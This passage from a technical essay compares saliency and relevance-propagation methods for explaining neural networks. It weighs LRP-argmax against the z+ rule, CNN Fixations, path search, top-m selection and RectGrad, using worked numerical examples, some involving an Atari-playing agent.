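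When Biparva and Tsotsos switched off the grouping step in the convolutional layers, the maps highlighted the object less sharply and included more of the background. They concluded that the networks rely heavily on features from across the whole image. If so, the grouping step produces better boxes by leaving out evidence that the network used, which makes the maps less faithful to the network.

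*Selective Segmentation Networks Using Top-Down Attention* (2020) later used the sparse downward pass inside the network to adjust the features that the network uses to outline objects. There, the pass helps produce the output instead of explaining it.

### CNN Fixations records positions without amounts

*CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017), the method from which Huber and colleagues took their idea, traces a predicted label back to a set of points on the image without giving scores. Mopuri and colleagues loosely compare these points to the places where human eyes come to rest.

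In the fully connected layers, CNN Fixations keeps every input that made a positive contribution. For the example unit, it keeps the inputs that contributed 4, 3 and 2, and it would also keep one that contributed 0.01. It therefore selects the same inputs as the z+ rule but weights them equally rather than by contribution.

It is much more selective in the convolutional layers. For each unit on the trace, it adds up the contributions within each channel and picks the channel with the largest sum. It then picks the position in that channel with the largest contribution. The result can differ from LRP-argmax. Suppose a unit's window covers three positions in two channels:

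| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Channel B | 5 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

CNN Fixations picks channel A and then one of its three tied positions. LRP-argmax compares all six contributions and picks the 5 in channel B. The z+ rule would give 64% of the relevance to channel A (21% to each position) and 36% to the 5.

CNN Fixations chooses the channel first, which finds the more important feature, but it then follows a weaker unit than LRP-argmax does. Removing channel A would lower the unit's total from 13 to 4, so the feature that channel A detects matters more than the one that channel B detects. But removing only the unit of channel A that CNN Fixations follows would lower the total to 10, while removing the unit that LRP-argmax follows would lower it to 8.

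CNN Fixations also removes duplicates at each convolutional layer, so a unit chosen by fifty others counts the same as a unit chosen by one. LRP-argmax would add up the relevance from all fifty. When the trace reaches the image, a Gaussian blur turns the points into a heat map. Its brightness measures how densely the points are packed, not how much each pixel contributed.

Mopuri and colleagues found no significant difference between moving the trace to the best position within the chosen channel and leaving it at the position of the unit above. To save computation, they kept the position fixed in all their experiments, so only the pooling layers could shift a point. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether following the strongest position through convolutional layers works, which LRP-argmax depends on.

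A student thesis from the same research group suggests that the choice can matter. In *Per-Pixel Feedback for improving Semantic Segmentation*, Ganeshan (2017) adapted an earlier form of CNN Fixations to networks that label every pixel of an image. This form kept a chosen number of top contributors for each unit. He compared versions in which the points moved in no convolutional layers, in all of them, or only in those with ordinary windows. (The other convolutional layers had windows with gaps between the inputs to cover a wider area.) When the points could move in every convolutional layer, more of them landed outside the object.

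Ganeshan took this as a sign that the strongest activations came from outside the object, but he preferred the restricted version for finding important regions because its points looked better to him. STNet's grouping step involves the same trade-off, because a point outside the object may look like an error and still be faithful to the network. Ganeshan's finding may be specific to networks with gapped windows, which would explain why Mopuri and colleagues saw no such effect in their networks.

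### Max-pooling layers really do have a winner

Even dense versions of LRP follow a single winner at max-pooling layers. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) use such a version to explain a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. Each channel scores every position in the text, and a pooling layer keeps only the channel's highest score. On the way back, the position with that score receives all of the channel's relevance. They call this a "winner-take-all" redistribution, and in the network's other layers they divide relevance in proportion to contributions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) treat max-pooling the same way in an image classifier. Excitation Backprop and CNN Fixations also follow a single winner at these layers.

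They can all agree here because a max-pooling unit outputs one of its inputs. If the inputs are 4, 3 and 2, the output is 4, and it would still be 4 if the 3 and the 2 were zero. A weighted sum with contributions of 4, 3 and 2 outputs 9, but it would output only 4 without the two smaller contributions.

The same point follows from the proportional rules. For a given image, one can write a max-pooling unit as a weighted sum in which the largest input has a weight of 1 and all the others have a weight of 0:

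$$\max(4, 3, 2) = 1 \cdot 4 + 0 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 2$$

The contributions are then 4, 0 and 0, so both the signed proportional rule and the z+ rule send all the relevance to the first input. The winner-take-all rule does the same, so at a max-pooling layer it matches the dense rules rather than simplifying them.

This argument doesn't extend to average pooling, which is a weighted sum with equal weights, so Zhang and colleagues divide the signal there in proportion. Mopuri and colleagues follow the highest activation in pooling layers generally, reasoning that most networks use max-pooling. In a network that uses average pooling, this would discard inputs that helped form the output.

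Even at a max-pooling layer, the output can stay high without the input that receives all the relevance. If the input of 4 disappeared, the output would fall only to 3, the value of the runner-up. In a text network, when a post repeats a phrase word for word, a channel gives both copies the same score. If that is the channel's highest score, the rule assigns all of the channel's relevance to one copy, even though deleting that copy would not change the channel's output.

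The Atari network has no pooling layers, so every winner that LRP-argmax follows there is one term in a weighted sum, and the other terms also contributed to the result.

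## What is lost when only winners are followed down to the input?

The winner-take-all rule drops the losing contributions at each unit, and these omissions add up from layer to layer. This is easiest to see when the rule runs all the way to the pixels, although Huber and colleagues switch to the z+ rule for the last step. The small example networks here use invented numbers, not measurements from a trained agent.

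### Paths merge and never part

Each unit passes its relevance to only one unit in the layer below, so the number of units with relevance cannot increase at a winner-take-all step. If 100 units have relevance, at most 100 units in the layer below receive it, and fewer do if some of the 100 share a recipient.

Each unit passes all the relevance it receives to one winner in the layer below, and the choice of winner doesn't depend on which units above sent the relevance. Paths that meet at a unit therefore follow the same route down to the input, and the relevance from each starting unit ends at one pixel. If the rule starts from a single output unit and applies at every layer, the map consists of one pixel, however large the image is.

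In the Atari network from Huber's dissertation, the winner-take-all steps start at the third convolutional layer. That layer's size limits how much of the input the rule can mark.

| Layer | Grid | Channels | Units or input values | Most that can hold relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third convolutional | 11 × 11 | 64 | 7,744 | 7,744 |
| Second convolutional | 11 × 11 | 64 | 7,744 | 7,744 |
| First convolutional | 21 × 21 | 32 | 14,112 | 7,744 |
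| Input (four frames) | 84 × 84 | 4 | 28,224 | 7,744 |

At most 27% of the input values can receive relevance. Without padding at the borders, the same windows would produce grids of 20, 9 and 7 positions per side. The third layer would then have 3,136 units, which would lower the limit to 11%.

The real number should be well below the limit, because inactive third-layer units receive no relevance from the fully connected layers and merging reduces the number further. If all 7,744 third-layer units held relevance and each picked one of its 576 inputs at random, only about 4,900 second-layer units would hold relevance after this one step. Away from the border, a second-layer unit is an input to 576 third-layer units, and the chance that none of them picks it is (575/576)<sup>576</sup>, or about 37%. The paths probably merge faster than this because actual winners are not random, and a very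 active unit with large weights can win at many of the units it feeds.

A dense rule can spread the relevance of one third-layer unit over the unit's whole receptive field of 36 by 36 pixels in all four frames, or 5,184 input values. The winner-take-all rule follows only one of the about 75 million paths (576 × 512 × 256) from the unit to those values.

### Local winners can lead to the wrong pixel

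Suppose two units, A and B, contribute 6 and 4 to an output of 10. A draws 24% of its activation from pixel p and 19% from each of four other pixels. B draws all of its activation from pixel q.

| Pixel | z+ rule | Winner-take-all rule | Fall in output if the pixel is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1.44 | 10 | 1.44 |
| Each of the four others | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 |
| q | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The winner-take-all rule assigns the whole output to p and nothing to q, although q matters almost three times as much. Each step picked the largest contribution available, since A contributed more than B, and p contributed more to A than any other pixel did. But the comparison between A and B ignores how thinly A's support is spread across pixels. Computer scientists call a procedure greedy if it takes the best immediate option at every step, and greedy procedures often miss the best overall result.

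In this example, the z+ rule's relevances exactly match the effect of removing each pixel, but only because the example has no biases or negative contributions. In a real network, the two can differ.

Comparing whole paths makes the mistake visible. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, treat ordinary LRP as a sum over all the paths from the output to an input. A path's relevance is the starting relevance multiplied by the share that each unit on the path passes to the next:

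$$R_{\text{path}} = R_{\text{start}} \cdot s_1 \cdot s_2 \cdots s_L$$

The path through A to p has a relevance of 10 × 0.6 × 0.24 = 1.44, and the path through B to q has a relevance of 10 × 0.4 × 1 = 4. The winner-take-all rule follows the first path and assigns it a relevance of 10.

The winner-take-all rule exaggerates the winning path's relevance more as depth increases. If the winner's share is 30% at each of three layers, the winning path keeps 2.7% of the starting relevance under the z+ rule and 100% under the winner-take-all rule.

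### Searching for the strongest whole path

One could look for the path with the highest relevance instead of choosing a winner at each step. Checking every path is infeasible in a deep network because the number of paths multiplies with each layer. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023), in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this with the max-product algorithm, a standard tool for finding the most likely configuration of a probabilistic model.

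The algorithm works down from the output and stores, for each unit, the relevance of the strongest path that reaches it. Since that path must arrive through one of the units above, the algorithm multiplies each of their stored values by the share that leads to the new unit, and keeps the largest product. In the example, it stores 6 for A and 4 for B, then 6 × 0.24 = 1.44 for p, 1.14 for each of the four other pixels and 4 for q. Pixel q has the largest value, and tracing it back gives the path through B.

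A search can safely drop the weaker paths into a unit. Any continuation below that unit multiplies all the paths by the same shares, so a weaker path can never overtake the strongest. This reasoning fails if shares can be negative, because two negative shares multiply to a positive number. Xiong and colleagues therefore search by absolute size and discard the paths whose relevance is negative. The shares of the z+ rule are never negative, so a search based on them would not need this correction.

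Xiong and colleagues developed the search for graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules or social networks, but state that it works for any feed-forward network. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of layers. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar result for gradients. Ordinary backpropagation adds up the gradients of all paths. Replacing the addition with a maximum yields the strongest path, and the computation still grows only with the number of connections. So greedy descent is simple, but saving computation is not much of a reason to prefer it.

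Some evidence suggests that the strongest path can be informative. Du and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether the first number in a sequence of ten appeared again later. A transformer compares items by matching the "query" of one with the "keys" of the others, so they expected the repeated number's keys to matter most. As expected, the strongest gradient paths ran through those keys. But the experiment used gradients and a task with an obvious solution, so it is weak evidence about LRP in a game-playing agent. Huber and colleagues did not compare their greedy paths with the strongest ones, and it is not known how often the two would differ.

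### Evidence that several units share

Following only the strongest path from each unit can miss the most important pixel. Suppose three units each have a relevance of 10. Each gets 4 from a pixel that only it uses, 3.5 from a pixel that all three use, and 2.5 from another pixel of its own. The shared pixel contributes 10.5 in total, more than any other, but it receives no relevance because each unit passes all of its relevance to the pixel that contributed 4.

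| Pixel | z+ rule | Winner-take-all rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's strongest pixel (three in all) | 4 | 10 |
| The common pixel | 10.5 | 0 |
| Each unit's weakest pixel (three in all) | 2.5 | 0 |

The common pixel supplies 35% of the total, more than any other. But it comes second at every unit, so the winner-take-all rule gives it no relevance, and this would be true even if a hundred units relied on it. In a game, the player's own ship might well be treated this way, since many units could depend a little on where it is while each depends more on a particular enemy.

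Searching for the strongest path does not help, because the best path to the common pixel has a relevance of only 3.5. Xiong and colleagues say of their own method that many weak paths can add up to a strong connection. They doubt that a single path is always informative enough, and they extend the search to the *K* strongest. With *K* = 6 in the example, the search finds the three paths with relevance 4 and the three with relevance 3.5. Adding up the relevance at each pixel gives the common pixel 10.5, which ranks it first again.

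Their main experiments also use coarser paths between the nodes of a graph. Each node contains many units, and the method sums their relevance. In one experiment, they simulated an epidemic among 1,000 people and trained a network to predict who would be infected after four steps. The five strongest paths recovered the true chain of infection with a recall of 94%. This result supports selecting paths between meaningful parts of the input, but it is weaker support for following single units, because summing relevance within a node preserves some of the shared evidence that a single winner would lose.

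If three channels at one position in a convolutional network contribute 3 each and a single channel at another position contributes 4, the winner-take-all rule selects the channel that contributed 4, although the first position contributed 9 in total. Adding up the channels at each position before comparing positions would select the first position instead.

A dark area in a winner-take-all map is hard to interpret because a pixel there could contribute to many units and narrowly lose at each one. For a screen from the game Space Invaders, Huber and colleagues' sparse map left out the obstacles that shield the player, while the z+ map highlighted all of them. They concluded that the agent was not paying attention to the obstacles and suggested that an optimal strategy might not need them. But the obstacles could also be missing because they narrowly lost at many units, so their absence doesn't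 establish that the agent ignored them. Covering the obstacles and checking whether the agent's estimates change would be a more direct test.

### Evidence that only counts together

Some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a unit has a bias of −6 and two contributions of 4 and 3, so its activation is 1. Removing either input would reduce the activation to zero. The winner-take-all rule marks only the input that contributed 4, so a viewer could easily think that input alone was sufficient. The z+ rule marks both, but its map doesn't show that both are required.

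No single frame of the Atari agent's four-frame input shows which way a ball is travelling. If the rule followed only winners down to the input, each path would end at a pixel in one frame, so no single path would capture the movement. The dense last step in Huber and colleagues' method avoids this for any movement that a first-layer unit detects on its own, but it cannot restore positions that the rule discarded in higher layers.

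Xiong and colleagues (2022) describe a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations. The network relies strongly on a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) together with the carbon ring next to it. They point out that the property comes from this combination, not from single atoms. An explanation that marked only the atom with the largest contribution would miss the combination.

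### Tiny changes can move the whole score

Montavon and colleagues list continuity among the properties that an explanation should have, meaning that nearly equivalent inputs should get nearly equivalent explanations. They measure how badly a method violates this by looking for the largest change in the map relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert R(x) - R(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

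The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the relevance of all pixels, and the denominator is the distance between the two inputs.

Suppose an output is the sum of two pixels with values of 5.01 and 5.00. The winner-take-all rule gives the first pixel a relevance of 10.01 and the second none. If the first pixel drops to 4.99, it gets none and the second gets 9.99. The input changed by 0.02 and the map by 20, a ratio of 1,000. This ratio grows without limit as the starting values get closer to a tie. Under the z+ rule, each pixel's relevance equals its value, so the map also changes by 0.02 and the ratio is 1.

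The jump at the tie comes entirely from the rule, since both pixels supply about half of the output before and after it. In max-pooling, by contrast, the layer itself switches from one input to another. Montavon and colleagues still recommend dividing relevance in proportion to the activations at pooling layers, for continuity. A pool with activations of 4, 3 and 2 and a relevance of 4 would then send down 1.78, 1.33 and 0.89. This makes the map smoother but gives relevance to inputs that the layer ignored. The choice is easier in a weighted sum, where dividing the relevance is both smoother and more accurate.

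A full map from the Atari network contains relevance from many third-layer units, so a switch at one of them usually moves only a small part of the total. But a unit lower down may have collected relevance from many paths, and a switch there moves all of it. Over consecutive frames, the bright area could jump from one object to another even though the agent's calculation barely changed. A viewer might mistake this for a change in what the agent relies on.

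Montavon and colleagues tested continuity by sliding a handwritten digit across an image and recording the relevance in each quarter. The relevance changed fairly smoothly under a dense form of LRP but varied strongly under two gradient-based methods, even though the network's output did not. The test did not include a winner-take-all rule for the weighted sums, so there is no measurement of how often such jumps occur in practice.

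### When little is lost

The rule leaves out little if one contributor dominates at every unit on the path. Under the z+ rule, the relevances of all paths from a starting unit add up to that unit's relevance. If the greedy path accounts for more than half of this total, it is the strongest path, and its pixel is the brightest in a z+ map of that unit. Over three layers, this requires the winner's share to be about 79% at each layer. Such shares are probably uncommon when units have hundreds of inputs, although a smaller share can still lead to the brightest pixel.

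Du and colleagues use entropy to measure how widely a network's gradient is spread over its paths. With π<sub>p</sub> for the fraction that path *p* carries, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_p \pi_p \ln \pi_p$$

The entropy is zero when one path carries all the relevance and highest when all paths carry the same amount. The formula works equally well with the shares from the z+ rule. In the example with A and B, the entropy is 1.64, the same as for about five equally strong paths, so a single path is a poor summary. If one path carried 90% and another 10%, the entropy would be 0.33, the same as for about 1.4 equally strong paths.

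Such a measurement is more reliable than a guess based on how simple the task looks. Du and colleagues expected small transformers to spread their gradients over more paths on harder tasks, but their results contradicted this. Among tasks with two possible answers, the harder ones even seemed to have lower entropy. So a simple game doesn't guarantee that an agent's calculation runs along a few strong paths.

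The loss may also be harmless if the winner and the losers belong to the same object. Montavon and colleagues note that relevance can be summed over a region, such as a box around an object. If all seven pixels in the shared-evidence example were part of one alien, both rules would give that alien a total of 30, so a viewer who only wanted to know which alien mattered would lose nothing.

Grouping helps less when the evidence comes from different objects. If p and its four neighbours were on one alien and q on another, the z+ rule would give the two aliens 6 and 4, while the winner-take-all rule would give them 10 and 0. A viewer of the winner-take-all map would correctly learn which alien mattered more, but not that the other one mattered at all.

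The distance between a winner and the losers is limited, because the receptive field of a third-layer unit in the Atari network covers less than a fifth of the screen. But aliens and ghosts are much smaller than that, so several may fit inside one receptive field.

### What the z+ rule also leaves out

A z+ map also leaves out parts of the calculation, and a sparse map leaves out some of the same parts. The most serious omission is negative evidence. Suppose an output is the sum of two units, A = x + y and B = z − x, each followed by ReLU. If the pixel values are x = 3, y = 2 and z = 5, then A is 5, B is 2 and the output is 7.

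| Pixel | Fall in output if the pixel is set to zero | Signed proportional rule | z+ rule | Winner-take-all rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Removing x would not change the output, because A would lose 3 and B would gain 3. The z+ rule still ranks x first because it includes x's support for A but not its opposition to B. The winner-take-all rule has the same flaw and assigns x the entire output. Only the signed rule cancels the two effects. However, it overstates z's effect, because without z, B would stop at zero instead of falling to −3.

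Montavon and colleagues say that explanations need negative relevance when a prediction is uncertain, because some inputs may then contradict it. An agent with two almost equally good moves may be in a similar situation, and its viewers would probably want to know what counted against the move it chose.

In their 2023 paper, Xiong and colleagues analyze a prediction for a molecule known to cause mutations. The ten strongest positive paths picked out the group of atoms responsible. A full LRP analysis also marked carbon atoms that had counted against the prediction. Xiong and colleagues consider this negative relevance useful too, even though their faster method leaves it out.

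A z+ map also doesn't show which routes the relevance took. A pixel with a relevance of 10.5 looks the same whether it supported three units or only one. In the simulated epidemic, the strongest paths showed a whole chain of infection from the first carrier to the person in question, while scores for single people or contacts showed only parts of it. The winner-take-all rule also follows such routes through the network, but its saliency map shows only where they end.

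## Which schemes lie between one winner and a dense map?

A method can be more selective than the z+ rule without keeping only one winner. The timing of the selection also matters. In the shared-evidence example, the common pixel received nothing because the method selected a winner for each unit before adding up the pixel's shares. A method that added the shares before selecting would have kept that pixel.

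### Thresholding a finished map

The simplest way to select late is to run the z+ rule down to the pixels and then blank out every value below a threshold *t*:

$$R_i' = \begin{cases} R_i & \text{if } R_i \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Huber and colleagues applied a threshold to a z+ map, showing only the 42 largest values for a screen of 7,056 pixels. For a Space Invaders screen, the result looked much like their LRP-argmax map. For a MsPacman screen, the same cut-off removed the player's position, which LRP-argmax had highlighted. They concluded that a threshold, unlike LRP-argmax, needs adjusting for each new game.

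This is a fair objection to a fixed number of pixels, although it rests on one screen per game. A threshold could instead adapt to the map by keeping the smallest set of pixels that holds half of the total relevance, which might take 40 pixels when a few aliens dominate and 400 in a busy maze. Someone still has to choose the share, but it may carry over between games better than a pixel count. Huber and colleagues did not try this. Their own rule also involved a choice based on how the maps looked. They stopped following winners at the first convolutional layer because the maps became too sparse.

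They also object that deleting values breaks conservation. A thresholded map is no longer proportional to the Q-value, which makes different maps harder to compare. Rescaling the remaining values solves this. In the four-input example, keeping the two largest z+ messages leaves 3.56 and 2.67, a total of 6.22. Multiplying both by 8/6.22 gives 4.57 and 3.43, which restores the total of 8.

Rescaling distorts the individual values. Suppose two screens both have a Q-value of 10, and the surviving pixels hold 6 of it on the first screen and 3 on the second. Rescaling would raise an enemy with a relevance of 1 on both screens to 1.67 on the first and 3.33 on the second, as if it had doubled in importance, while the unscaled maps would show it equally bright. Printing the Q-value next to an unscaled map would let a viewer compare both totals and objects. LRP-argmax doesn't allow this, because it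 always puts the full Q-value on the few routes it follows. Conservation is therefore a weak reason to prefer LRP-argmax to a threshold.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) gives a better argument against selecting so late. It studies gradient-based maps, where irrelevant features in the upper layers start with small gradients. Backpropagation multiplies these gradients layer after layer, and Kim and colleagues observed that the noise grows on the way down until it covers plain backgrounds. A threshold applied at that point can't separate the noise from the signal. When they cut other methods' maps to roughly the sparsity of their own method's maps, the cut maps still highlighted parts of the background.

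The argument is weaker for z+ maps. Under the z+ rule, a unit's messages never add up to more than its relevance, so relevance that reaches the background can spread out in lower layers, but its total can't grow.

### Keeping several contributors at each unit

Selection inside the backward pass can start from a small change to the winner-take-all rule. Each unit keeps its *m* largest positive contributors and divides its relevance among them in proportion. (The usual name is top-k selection, but *k* already stands for a unit here.) Writing *T*<sub>k</sub> for the inputs that unit *k* keeps, the messages are:

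$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{i \in T_k} (a_i w_{ik})^+}\,R_k & \text{if } j \in T_k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This scheme is LRP-argmax when *m* = 1, provided the winner's contribution is positive, and the z+ rule when *m* equals the number of inputs. It conserves relevance for every *m* in between, as long as the unit has at least one positive contribution.

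Even *m* = 2, which allows two contributors per unit, corrects two of the errors described in the previous section. In the example with units A and B, the winner-take-all rule gave all the relevance to A's strongest pixel. With *m* = 2, that pixel gets 3.35 and B's pixel gets 4, so they rank in the right order. In the shared-evidence example, the common pixel gets 14 and ranks first again, although its z+ relevance is only 10.5. A pixel that came third at every unit would still get none.

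The number of routes grows with each layer. With *m* = 10 in the two winner-take-all steps of the Atari network, the relevance of one third-layer unit could reach 100 of the 2,048 first-layer units in its receptive field. A fixed *m* also suits some units better than others. A second input adds little when the first makes up 90% of a unit's positive total, but if 500 inputs contribute equally, two of them account for only 0.4% of it.

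Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, let the number vary from unit to unit. They look for the smallest set of inputs *K* whose contributions reach a share θ of the unit's value before ReLU, *z*<sub>k</sub>:

$$\min |K| \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{j \in K} a_j w_{jk} \ge \theta\, z_k$$

The procedure starts at the output for the predicted class and repeats for every unit it keeps. Qiu and colleagues call the resulting set of units and connections the effective path. For the example unit, *z*<sub>k</sub> is 8. At θ = 0.5 the target is 4, and the first input reaches it alone. Reaching the target takes two inputs at θ = 0.6 and three at θ = 0.9.

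The effective path is a binary mask, so conservation doesn't apply to it. Dividing relevance in proportion within each set would turn the procedure into an LRP rule that conserves relevance. Qiu and colleagues needed only a mask because they wanted to detect adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Such images tend to activate a different path from normal images of the predicted class.

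The target is a share of the net sum, which negative contributions lower. Stronger negative evidence therefore makes the set smaller, whereas in STNet it makes the set larger.

| Contributions | Net sum | Effective path at θ = 0.9 | STNet, before grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, −1 | 8 | 4, 3 and 2 | 4 |
| 4, 3, 2, −5 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, −8.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4, 3 and 2 |

STNet seems more sensible in the last row. The input that contributed 4 could not have kept the unit active against −8.9 by itself, so it is odd to mark only that input. Selecting inputs to cover a share of the positive total would avoid this problem, because the selected set would be the same in all three rows.

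The same detail affects how much one can conclude from the size of these paths. Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) report that paths in *Ptolemy*, a later system that also detects adversarial images, generally contain fewer than 5% of a network's units even at θ = 0.9. A path this small may still omit most of the positive evidence, so its size doesn't show that a few inputs account for nearly all of it. For example, if a unit's positive contributions total 100 and its negative contributions total −90, its net sum is 10. Positive contributions of 9 are then enough to reach 90% of that sum, and 91% of the positive evidence may lie outside the path.

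Finding the smallest set also requires the computer to store every contribution until the network has finished and then sort them. Gan and colleagues put the extra memory at 9 to 420 times the normal amount. They therefore offer a version that keeps every contribution above an absolute threshold. This version needs no sorting and stores only one bit per contribution. With a threshold of 2.5, the example unit keeps its first two inputs. But a unit with many small contributions may keep none, which ends the path through it.

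### Making a whole layer compete

Kim and colleagues' own method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, makes all the units in a layer compete with one another. It sends a gradient backwards from the output. When a gradient *g*<sub>j</sub> reaches unit *j*, RectGrad multiplies it by the unit's activation to get an importance score, and the gradient continues only if the score exceeds a threshold τ:

$$g_j' = \begin{cases} g_j & \text{if } a_j\, g_j > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

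RectGrad sets the threshold in each layer at the *q*th percentile of that layer's scores. With *q* = 98, it keeps about 2% of a layer's units, which would be 155 of the 7,744 units in the Atari network's third convolutional layer. At the input, it multiplies the remaining gradients by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

A unit's gradient combines its effects through all the surviving units above it, so evidence that several units share counts in full before RectGrad selects anything. This is an advantage over the winner-take-all rule. But under RectGrad a large object can crowd out a small one. If 200 units on the large object score higher than any unit on the small one, the small object gets none of the 155 places. LRP-argmax has no such cutoff, because every unit that holds relevance passes it on.

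Kim and colleagues justify their score with an example in which the output is *a*<sub>1</sub> + 10*a*<sub>2</sub> − 100*a*<sub>3</sub> + 1000*a*<sub>4</sub>. If the activations are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. The first input has the largest activation but adds only 3. The fourth has the largest gradient but is inactive, and the third has the largest absolute contribution but lowers the output. Selecting the largest signed contribution picks the second input, which raises the output most. LRP-argmax uses the same criterion, so the example also supports that part of its design.

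RectGrad does not conserve the output. The four-input unit outputs 8, but its inputs' scores would sum to 7 if RectGrad kept the top two and 9 if it kept the top three.

The useful range of *q* was narrow. On photographs of a cabbage butterfly, Kim and colleagues found the maps incomprehensible at *q* = 0. The maps improved up to 20 and then hardly changed until 80. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because ReLU sets most activations to zero, which keeps the threshold near zero throughout that range. With a threshold of exactly zero, RectGrad is the same as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Between 80 and 90 the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass, and above 95 they showed the spots on its wings. All of these maps explain the same decision, so someone who saw only the last one could easily think the flowers played no part.

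Cutting off gradients abruptly also makes the maps rough. As an optional remedy, Kim and colleagues divide the gradient at max-pooling layers in proportion to the activations. The combination is odd because it selects winners in weighted sums, where every term contributes to the output, but shares credit in max-pooling layers, where only the largest activation does.

The final multiplication by the pixel values causes a more serious problem. Brocki and Chung (2020), in *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, pasted black squares onto half of 4,000 photographs and trained a network to detect them, which it did with 99.8% accuracy. The square was the only useful evidence, yet RectGrad gave every pixel inside it a score of zero, because a black pixel has the value zero. Many classifiers shift pixel values so that zero means mid-grey, and RectGrad then misses grey objects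 instead, such as great grey owls. Brocki and Chung leave out the multiplication, which lets dark pixels appear, but the map then shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel instead of how much the pixel contributed.

Selecting units at every layer also doesn't ensure that a map depends on the whole network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found in *When Explanations Lie* that maps from RectGrad and several dense methods, including LRP, did not depend on the parameters in later layers.

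In *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Sarmiento and colleagues prune the flow of relevance in LRP layer by layer. They leave the network intact, so a unit that drops out for one image can remain for another.

The exact wording of a selection rule can greatly change how many units it keeps. *Neural Network Interpretability With Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bhati, Neha and colleagues, 2024) selects units with a cut-off at one standard deviation below the mean score. The rule in the text keeps the units above the cut-off, but the pseudocode sets those units to zero and keeps the rest. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the rule in the text would keep about 84% of the units and the pseudocode about 16%.

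### A sliding scale between z+ and one winner

All of these schemes have a cut-off, so a small change in a contribution can remove an input completely. A smooth transition is also possible. As an illustration, suppose each unit raises its positive contributions to a power *p* before dividing its relevance:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{\left((a_j w_{jk})^+\right)^p}{\sum_i \left((a_i w_{ik})^+\right)^p}\,R_k$$

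The messages add up to *R*<sub>k</sub> for any *p*. For the four-input unit they are:

| Power *p* | First input (4) | Second input (3) | Third input (2) | Fourth input (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (z+ rule) | 3.56 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.41 | 2.48 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.80 | 1.84 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Limit as *p* grows (winner-take-all) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature setting in *Playing the Network Backward* has a similar effect.

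The power also controls how abruptly the map changes near a tie. In the earlier example with two nearly equal pixels, the z+ map changed by the same amount as the input, and the winner-take-all map changed by 1,000 times as much. At *p* = 4, the map changes by four times as much as the input. For two nearly equal inputs, the ratio of map change to input change is roughly *p*, so a moderate power avoids sudden jumps.

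However, it doesn't avoid errors in the ranking. In the example with units A and B, B's pixel matters most. At *p* = 2 it still receives more relevance than A's strongest pixel (3.08 against 1.97), but at *p* = 3 it receives less (2.29 against 2.58). All six pixels still receive relevance at *p* = 3, so a map can rank pixels wrongly long before it looks sparse.

### The epsilon and gamma rules

The epsilon rule thins out a map by losing relevance along the way. It adds a constant ε to the denominator of the signed rule, which for a unit with a positive sum gives:

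$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

With ε = 2 and no bias, a unit with an activation of 8 passes on 8/10, or 80%, of its relevance, and a unit with an activation of 0.5 passes on 0.5/2.5, or 20%. The rest is lost, and the loss compounds if this happens at several layers. After three layers, a route through units with an activation of 8 keeps 51% of its relevance, while a route through units with an activation of 0.5 keeps less than 1%.

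The epsilon rule therefore favours routes through strongly active units, but it doesn't single out one of a unit's inputs. The four-input unit sends 3.2, 2.4, 1.6 and −0.8, which are the signed rule's messages reduced by a fifth. No value of ε would make the first input the sole winner. The rule doesn't conserve total relevance, and the error varies from image to image, although rescaling can restore the total here too.

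The choice of ε depends on the size of the activations, which can differ between layers, so a value that has no effect in one layer may absorb almost all the relevance in another. When ε is negligible, epsilon-LRP becomes the signed proportional rule. Kim and colleagues leave epsilon-LRP out of their measurements because they consider it equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in a ReLU network. This can't hold for a large ε, because that product doesn't depend on ε.

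The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, write it as:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_i a_i (w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}\,R_k$$

Here *w*<sup>+</sup> is the weight with negative values set to zero, and γ ≥ 0 is a free parameter. Setting γ = 0 gives the signed rule. As γ grows, the negative contributions matter less, and the rule approaches z+.

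| γ | First input (4) | Second input (3) | Third input (2) | Fourth input (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (signed rule) | 4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
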